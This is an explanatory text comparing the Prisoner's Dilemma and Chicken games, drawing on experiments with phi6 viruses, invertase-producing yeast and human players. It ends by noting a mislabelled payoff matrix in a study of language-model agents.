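In Chicken, defectors' relative fitness has to fall below 1 as they become common. A decline alone isn't enough to identify the game, because it can also occur in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) predict such a decline under strong selection whenever the population is structured or grows faster with more cooperators in it. They tested the second condition with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases molecules to scavenge iron.

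### A virus in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Paul Turner and Lin Chao measured all four payoffs in phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. Several phi6 viruses can infect the same cell, where they share the proteins each codes for. A virus that makes more of these proteins is a cooperator, and one that makes fewer but takes a bigger share is a defector.

*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the defectors arose. Three populations evolved for 250 generations with five viruses per bacterium, and three others with one virus per 500 bacteria. If viruses land on cells at random, fewer than 1% have a cell to themselves in the crowded populations, compared with 99.8% in the others. The crowded populations became fitter than their ancestor when viruses shared cells, but did poorly when each virus infected a cell alone.

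In 1999 Turner and Chao took the virus ΦH2 from one of the crowded populations and grew it with the ancestor at five starting shares between 10% and 90%. ΦH2's relative fitness fell as its share rose. Extending the fitted line to both ends gave a fitness of 1.99 when ΦH2 was rare and 1.28 when it was common. To find P, they let each type infect cells separately and then mixed the infected cells, so that no cell contained both. ΦH2's relative fitness in this test was 0.83. With R set at 1, T is 1.99, P is 0.83, and S is 0.83/1.28, or 0.65.

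| Payoff to the row virus | Other is the ancestor | Other is ΦH2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor (cooperates)** | 1 | 0.65 |
| **ΦH2 (defects)** | 1.99 | 0.83 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a greed of 0.99 and a fear of only 0.18. The sign of fear depends on the 1.28, which is extrapolated because the ancestor never made up less than 10% of the mixture. But the whole confidence band around the line stayed above 1, and a second virus, from a different crowded population, gave nearly the same line.

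T + S is 2.64, more than 2R, so a mixture would be more productive than cooperators alone, as in Maynard Smith and Price's game between Hawk and Mouse. With these values, the average payoff would peak at 1.13 when about 60% of the population were ancestors.

Turner and Chao attribute the outcome to the mixing of unrelated viruses. The earlier formulas for players who meet their own type with probability r show how much mixing is needed. Fear is 0.18 − 0.35r and greed is 0.99 − 1.16r, so the ancestor can survive once r passes 0.51 and takes over once r passes 0.85. If a virus alone in a cell counts as having met its own type, and every other virus meets a random one, these thresholds correspond to about 0.67 and 0.16 viruses per bacterium, respectively. This estimate is rough because T and S were measured in cells with about five viruses each. If it is right, crowding should take phi6 from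 Harmony through Chicken to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

#### Are pairs the right model?

With an average of five viruses per cell, an infection involves more than two players. *Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) therefore fits Turner and Chao's data to a model of collective action, arguing that the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes pairs and all-or-nothing moves. *Rage against the mean* (2026), a perspective on measuring the fitness of individual viruses, notes that viruses reach cells at random times and that an early arrival may keep later ones out. The four payoffs are thus averages over cells with different numbers of viruses. They can predict which type spreads under the same conditions, but may not do so under others.

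How ΦH2 gains its advantage is also unsettled. Singhal and colleagues report that it produces fewer offspring than the ancestor when it infects a cell alone. In shared cells, its genome may get into more than its share of the protein shells that become new viruses. Preliminary data suggest that one of the virus's three genome segments causes the lower output in cells it infects alone, but nobody has shown that this segment also produces the advantage in shared cells.

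### The same virus with a different history

In their follow-up, *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao started from the same ancestor but let it evolve under strictly clonal conditions, in which viruses don't share cells with unrelated ones. They then competed the evolved cooperators against selfish viruses. Clonal evolution had changed the cooperators so that the payoffs now implied both types would coexist, as in Chicken.

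Chao and Elena (2017), in *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve*, summarise the 2003 result differently, saying that the selfish viruses were outcompeted once infection became clonal. Both accounts can be right, because the comparison of S with P matters only when the two types share cells. When each virus infects a cell alone, the more productive type wins.

Defectors that cannot reproduce without cooperators make the game Chicken almost by definition. Many viruses produce defective interfering particles, which have lost most of their genes and can reproduce only in a cell that also contains a complete virus. Turner and Chao pointed out in 1999 that a population of only these particles has a fitness of zero, so complete viruses can always invade it.

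Chao and Elena model how such particles evolve. When m viruses share a cell, each spends a fraction i of its effort copying its own genome and the rest making shared products. Whichever is scarcer, genomes or shared products, limits how many viruses the cell releases, and each virus's share of the offspring equals its share of the genome copies. Viruses that infect alone evolve i = 1/2. Viruses in groups of m evolve i = 1 − 1/m, which is 2/3 for groups of three. When these two strategies compete in groups of three, the payoffs are T = 0.178, R = 0.167, P = 0.111 and S = 0.106, which make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

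The model then lets a virus that makes no products at all shed its unused genes and copy itself faster, with i above 1. Such a virus can invade if its i exceeds

1 + 1/(m(m − 2))

which is 1.33 for groups of three, 1.13 for four and 1.02 for eight. After it invades, the population splits into extreme defectors and strong cooperators, and the game is Chicken. The threshold concerns greed, since it tells when the extreme defector can enter. S is above P as soon as the defector cannot reproduce without help. So in this model larger groups lead from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken, the opposite of what happens when a group splits a fixed benefit into smaller slices.

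Doebeli and Hauert describe a similar split without any loss of genes. Each player invests an amount from 0 to 1, and both benefit from the total. In one of their examples, an investment x has a cost of 4.56x − 1.6x², and a total of y brings each player 6y − 1.4y². The population first evolves to x = 0.6, where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. But the cost curve bends more than the benefit curve, so players who invest slightly more or slightly less than 0.6 do better than the rest. The population then splits into a group that invests nearly everything and a group that invests almost nothing. The payoffs between a full investor and a non-investor are T = 4.6, R = 3.44, S = 1.64 and P = 0, which is Chicken.

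### Yeast that digest sugar outside the cell

Baker's yeast prefers glucose and fructose. To live on sucrose (table sugar), it secretes an enzyme, invertase, that splits the sucrose into these sugars outside the cell, where neighbours can take them. In 2004 Duncan Greig and Michael Travisano compared ordinary yeast with a strain that lacked the invertase gene. The non-producers were less fit than the producers in sparse populations and fitter in dense ones.

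Greig and Travisano discussed their result as a Prisoner's Dilemma, while Doebeli and Hauert cite it as an example of a snowdrift game. Changing the density can show that defectors do better when they have enough neighbours to exploit, but not which game the microbes are playing. That depends on how a rare producer does among non-producers at the same density.

In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden varied the starting shares of producers and non-producers in well-mixed cultures. Producers increased when they were rare and declined when they were common, and the two strains settled at a stable mixture. The game was therefore Chicken, even though a producer keeps only about 1% of what it makes and the rest diffuses away, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a 2013 primer.

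Gore and colleagues attribute the coexistence to nonlinear benefits. Suppose a cell's growth depends on the sugar it gets, the maximum amount of sugar gives a benefit of 1, and producing invertase subtracts c from the benefit. A lone producer keeps 1% of the sugar it releases, and a lone non-producer among producers gets 99% of the maximum. If growth is proportional to sugar, greed and fear are both c − 0.01. If growth rises steeply at first and then levels off, for example as the 0.15 power of the sugar, the first 1% of the sugar gives half the maximum benefit, because 0.01^0.15 is 0.50.

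| Growth | Greed | Fear | Harmony | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to sugar | c − 0.01 | c − 0.01 | c below 0.01 | never | c from 0.01 to 1 |
| levels off (power 0.15) | c − 0.0015 | c − 0.50 | c below 0.0015 | c from 0.0015 to 0.50 | c from 0.50 to 1 |

With c = 0.02, the first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second is Chicken with about 4% producers. The microbes, the enzyme and the leak are the same in both rows, so you can't tell which game the microbes are playing just from knowing that a cell gives away 99% of its product.

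The experimenters could also move the population from one game to the other. Their producer strain couldn't make the amino acid histidine, so restricting histidine increased the burden of cooperating. Adding glucose made invertase less useful. Both changes lowered the producers' share, and large enough changes let the non-producers take over, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* tests a model of the yeast's metabolism on this system and lists the same three outcomes (Prisoner's Dilemma, snowdrift and dominant producers), depending on the burden of making the enzyme and the fraction of sugar captured. A larger captured fraction favours producers. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, a 2024 study, found this effect in a microbial population.

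#### What else the yeast experiments complicate

Ordinary yeast makes little invertase when glucose is plentiful, and *Games microbes play*, the abstract of a 2010 talk on Gore's experiments, concludes that it cooperates only when competing with non-producers. Cooperating only then is the best reply in Chicken. It also means that the R of a pure culture of ordinary yeast isn't the payoff for steady cooperation.

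The same abstract reports that spatial structure always helped the producers, contrary to Hauert and Doebeli's lattice result. The conflict is only partial, because their lattices also raised cooperation when its cost was low, and other update rules gave different results. The invasion test requires shaken cultures, because clustered cooperators may spread even in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Changes in population density are harder to control for. Much of the theory holds population size constant, as the 2013 primer notes, but producers feed the whole culture, which changes the number of cells. Later experiments followed hundreds of yeast populations for 50 to 100 generations. Large populations with enough producers spiralled towards coexistence. Small populations collapsed even while the producers' share was rising, so a population can pass the invasion test and still go extinct.

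MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that a yeast population can do best with a mix of cells that make invertase and cells that don't.

### Which game is commoner in nature

Doebeli and Hauert argue that the snowdrift game may apply widely, because it arises whenever an act creates a common good that also benefits the individual who provides it. In *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, Hauert writes that the Prisoner's Dilemma receives "surprisingly little support" from evidence in biology. His examples include meerkats that watch for predators. The sentinel warns the others, but it also sees the danger first and gets a head start. Some staphylococci secrete an enzyme that destroys penicillin. A bacterium surrounded by producers gains by making less of the enzyme, but one with no producers nearby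 must make it to survive. *Coexisting with cheaters* uses a snowdrift model of enzyme production to explain why non-producers are so common, even though they are usually expected to ruin their communities. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015), a review of research on people, calls it a flawed assumption that every social dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cooperators often get something back, but the game is Chicken only if a lone cooperator gains more than it loses by cooperating (S > P). Nobody in this debate has estimated S and P for the meerkats or the staphylococci.

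Hauert also lists phi6 among the cases that remain largely unresolved. That understates the evidence from the 1999 experiment, which measured all four payoffs and found a Prisoner's Dilemma. The 2003 experiment showed that this result is specific to a particular pair of viruses under particular conditions. Which game phi6 plays depends on the viruses and the conditions, so counting species on each side of the dispute won't resolve it.

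Coexistence in the wild is also weak evidence for Chicken, because kinship, clumping, and movement between places where different types win can all preserve cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The test has to take place in a mixed culture, a condition that may be rare outside the laboratory.

In the best-studied case, yeast, Bozdag and Greig (2014) found that all 110 wild strains they examined made invertase (*The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*). If the strains are independent samples, non-producers are unlikely to make up more than about 3% of wild yeast. Three strains from sucrose-rich nectar had extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme, which fits adaptation to local sucrose levels better than a contest between cooperators and defectors. A well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma would have eliminated the producers, and Chicken would have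 kept some non-producers, though perhaps too few to show up in the sample. Wild yeast looks more like a population in Harmony, or one whose cells live mostly among relatives.

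## How people play the two games

If people cared only about their own payoff and met once, they would never cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and would sometimes cooperate in Chicken. In experiments, people usually cooperate more in Chicken, but they also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the difference between the games is smaller than predicted.

### The same greed, with and without fear

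Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) compared the two games directly in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*. They recruited 96 students at the University of Lausanne and had 24 pairs play each game for 12 rounds. The students didn't know who their partners were, and the instructors told them the game could end after any round.

Two earlier experiments used simpler payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Colman (1979), in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, had 80 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 30 rounds, and another 80 play Chicken.

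| Experiment | T | R | S | P | Greed | Fear | Predicted cooperation, one round | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kümmerli and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | 400 | 300 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 29% |
| Kümmerli and colleagues, snowdrift game | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 50% | 48% |
| Colman, Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 29% |
| Colman, Chicken | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% | 50% (first round only) |

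Each experiment keeps greed the same in both games and changes only the sign of fear, so the comparison isolates the incentive that distinguishes them. The 19-percentage-point gap in the Lausanne experiment is far too large to be due to chance.

The close match with theory in Chicken is weak evidence that the theory is right. Both experiments used payoffs for which the mixed equilibrium is 50% cooperation, and people who chose at random would also cooperate half the time. A convincing test would use Chicken games with predicted cooperation rates other than 50%.

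Kümmerli and colleagues conclude that repetition raises cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only maintains it in the snowdrift game. But they compared repeated play with the theoretical prediction for a single round, not with people who played one. Repetition also changes the prediction, because steady cooperation can be an equilibrium in both games if players expect about twelve rounds. The 48% cooperation rate is therefore well below what the snowdrift game allows.

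They also classed 19 of the 96 students as playing something like Tit-for-Tat and 32 as playing something like Pavlov, and both groups earned more than the rest in both games. The Tit-for-Tat group kept cooperating after roughly a third of their partners' defections, whereas strict Tit-for-Tat always retaliates and so should struggle in Chicken. The classification is rough because it rests only on whether a player who had just exploited a cooperator then cooperated or defected again.

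Men and women played differently only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men, and women earned 1,441 points on average, against 783 for men. This contradicts a theory from social science that men defect out of greed and women out of fear. If that were true, the sexes should behave alike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where greed and fear are both reasons to defect, and women should cooperate more than men in the snowdrift game, where greed is the only reason.

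### Five types of player

Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, tested a much wider range of payoffs. At a games festival in Barcelona, 541 visitors each played between 13 and 18 rounds on tablets, with a new anonymous partner and a new game each round. R was always 10 and P was always 5, while T varied from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. The 121 combinations cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Harmony.

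The researchers calculated how often each person cooperated in each of the four games, then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar patterns. The algorithm found five groups.

| Type | Share of players | When they cooperate | In terms of greed and fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 20% | R > T | when there is no greed |
| Pessimists | 21% | S > P | when there is no fear |
| Envious | 30% | S ≥ T | only in some Harmony games |
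| Trustful | 17% | almost always | ignore both |
| Undefined | 12% | about half the time | ignore both |

The Pessimists are the only type whose play changes much at the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where S = P. The other four types make up about 80% of the players.

If each player followed their type's rule exactly, the cooperation rates would be close to those observed. The third column below is calculated from the shares above, leaving out games with ties.

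| Game | Predicted for self-interested players | If everyone followed their type's rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 23% | 29% |
| Chicken | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Stag Hunt | 50% | 43% | 46% |
| Harmony | 100% | 83% | 80% |

People cooperated more than theory predicts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and less than it predicts in Harmony. These differences cancel out in the average over all 121 games, in which people cooperated 49% of the time. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues describe this as very good agreement with the theoretical 50%.

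The type rules also differ from equilibrium theory within Chicken. The mixed equilibrium has 20% cooperation when T = 14 and S = 6, and 80% when T = 11 and S = 9. The type rules give 44% for both, because the Pessimists cooperate whenever S exceeds P, however small the difference. Simulated players who followed the rules cooperated at rates close to those observed across the 121 games, while the equilibrium predictions gave a very different pattern.

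The types held up in several checks. The algorithm still found five groups when the researchers dropped up to 55% of the players, and it found no meaningful groups after they shuffled the choices among players. But each person made only about four decisions in each game, so the rules describe groups better than they describe individuals.

The Barcelona players cooperated in 29% of their Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, although they never knowingly met the same partner twice. The Lausanne players, who kept the same partner for 12 rounds, cooperated at the same rate. The payoffs and participants differed, but the equal rates are a reason to doubt that keeping the same partner raised cooperation in Lausanne.

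### Groups and opposing teams

In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) compared the games in an online experiment. The 286 participants played six rounds in groups of four. In each round, a player could put between 0 and 10 units into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. In the snowdrift version, everyone lost all their points for the round if the pot held less than 10 units. Some groups also saw information about how the others had played.

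| Average contribution out of 10 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 6.05 | 6.44 |
| Information about others | 4.89 | 5.79 |

Contributions were slightly higher in the snowdrift game, by an estimated 0.39 units, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The design explains why the difference was so small. Each unit in the pot returns half a unit to the person who contributed it, so a self-interested player gives nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the snowdrift version, a player whose partners give nothing should put in all 10 units, which earns 5 points instead of 0. The group contributes exactly 10 units at equilibrium in that version, an average of 2.5 each. But players contributed about twice that in both versions, so a typical pot held 20 units or more. When the pot is well above 10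 units, the two versions have the same payoffs. The experiment shows that people contributed more than the equilibrium of either game, but it hardly tested what they do when others might give nothing.

Cooperation in Chicken also depends on who is playing whom. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, compared Chicken between two people, in a single group of four, and between two teams of two. The team version was meant to model conflicts such as strikes and wars, which are disastrous for both sides if neither yields. Its players faced a game of Chicken within their own team as well as against the other team. Players repeated each game and could signal before each round whether they intended to cooperate.

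Players cooperated considerably less in the team version than in either of the others. The team version and the single group both have four players and a coordination problem of the same size, so Bornstein and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the structure of the conflict rather than to the number of people. They explain in the later version of their paper that everyone in the team shares the benefits of winning, such as territory or higher wages, and they call these benefits public goods.

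### Why people depart from the predictions

People may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they care about their partners. A person who values their partner's payoff as much as their own would cooperate in every Prisoner's Dilemma in the Barcelona experiment, as the Trustful players mostly did. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues think the Trustful may instead expect others to cooperate, but that expectation alone isn't a reason to cooperate, because a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator.

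The Envious players fit the same model with a negative r. If players care only about the difference between their own payoff and the other player's (r = −1 in the earlier formulas), greed and fear both become T − S. They then cooperate only if S exceeds T, which is the rule the Envious followed apart from ties. Because T exceeds S in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the two are the same game for these players, who were the largest group.

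Concern for others does not seem to be the whole explanation. Both Prisoner's Dilemmas in the first table are donation games. A player should cooperate in the Lausanne version if r is above 0.25, but in Colman's only if r is above 0.5. If concern alone drove cooperation, the Lausanne students should have cooperated more, but the rates were the same. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments differed in other ways.

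People cooperate more in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly out of caution. Cooperating is risky in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it can lead to the worst payoff, but safe in Chicken. Colman therefore prefers to call the moves in Chicken "cautious" and "risky" rather than cooperative and competitive. The Pessimists are cautious in this sense, because they always choose the move whose worst result is least bad.

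Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues support this reading with a measure of risk aversion, on which Pessimists score 0.73 and Optimists 0.32. But the measure is based on how often a person cooperates in Chicken and defects in the Stag Hunt. The algorithm sorted people into types using those same choices, so Pessimists were bound to score high. An independent test would measure risk aversion with a separate task, such as a choice between gambles.

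Confusion probably explains a smaller part of the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the 12% of players classed as Undefined chose at random, they would cooperate in half of their Prisoner's Dilemma rounds and account for about 6 percentage points of the observed 29%. In Barcelona, cooperation also fell slightly over the rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rose slightly in Harmony, as expected if some players were still learning the rules.

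#### The story around the payoffs

How an experimenter presents a game can affect cooperation almost as much as which game it is. Colman gave some pairs a plain payoff table, let others play for real money, and gave a quarter of the pairs a business story with equivalent payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma story, two restaurant owners decided whether to put on an expensive floor show. Those pairs cooperated in about 18% of their choices, compared with 33% in the three abstract versions. This 15-point gap is close to the 19-point gap between the two games in Lausanne.

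In the Chicken story, two wholesalers sent vegetables to an island by sea or by air. Air was faster, but if both used it, the cargo had to wait for a larger plane and arrived very late. In the first round, 7 of 20 players chose the safe option, sea, compared with 32 of 58 in the abstract versions. That difference could be due to chance, but players of the story version were also the least cautious over all 30 rounds. Colman suggests that business stories bring out competitive motives and an admiration for risk-taking.

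How players reach a decision also affects what they choose. In an experiment described in the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*, 37% of players carried on instead of backing down in a single round of Chicken. In a four-round version, where the gap between winner and loser grew each round, 79% carried on in the last round, although its payoffs were the same as in the single-round game. Part of this difference may be selection, since players who back down early don't reach the last round.

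### Are points the payoffs people act on?

Experimenters control the points, but the theory concerns what people want. Colman tested how closely the two match by asking players to rate their satisfaction after each round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average correlation between a player's points and satisfaction was 0.685, so points explained slightly less than half of the variation in satisfaction. The correlation was lowest with the plain payoff table (0.60) and highest with the restaurant story (0.77), though these differences could be due to chance.

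Colman then looked at the 12 pairs whose satisfaction followed their points most closely. They cooperated 30% of the time, compared with 29% for all pairs. So cooperation in this experiment doesn't seem to have come mainly from people who disregarded the points, but 12 pairs are too few to be sure.

The link between points and money was weak in the other experiments. In Lausanne, 48 students played each game, and only the four highest scorers in each won a prize, of 10 to 40 Swiss francs. An extra 100 points was worth nothing to a student far from the top, and a student slightly behind had a reason to gamble. Kümmerli and colleagues argue that a different payment scheme would shift cooperation equally in both games, but they didn't test this. A scheme that rewards gambling could well affect the games differently, because cooperating is risky in the Prisoner's Dilemma and safe in Chicken.

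In Barcelona, players earned a lottery ticket for every 40 points, and the prizes were four shopping coupons worth €50 each. Players most often earned two tickets. If that was also the average, a ticket was worth about 18 cents and a point about half a cent. The largest greed or fear in any round, 5 points, was then worth roughly 2 cents. With so little at stake, a wish to beat a stranger or to be kind to one could easily outweigh the points.

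These weaknesses affect the measured cooperation rates more than the finding that people cooperate more in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That difference appeared in both Lausanne and Barcelona, under different payment schemes, and with both fixed and changing partners.

### When the name doesn't match the payoffs

Comparing experiments also requires checking that each one used the game it is said to use. The snowdrift story isn't enough to identify the game, which depends on the cost of digging and whether one driver can clear the road alone.

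Bruns tells the story as an example of Chicken, but adds that a person who tried alone would waste the effort. In that case the driver who stays in the car doesn't get home either. If getting home is worth 10 points and digging takes 6 points of effort, or 3 each when shared, the payoffs are R = 7, T = 0, P = 0 and S = −6. Greed is −7 and fear is 6, which makes this version a Stag Hunt.

The same problem affects research on AI agents. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents based on language models communicate in four games, but its matrix for "Snowdrift" has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is the paper's own Prisoner's Dilemma matrix with the two moves swapped, so it is a Prisoner's Dilemma whether the numbers are rewards or penalties.
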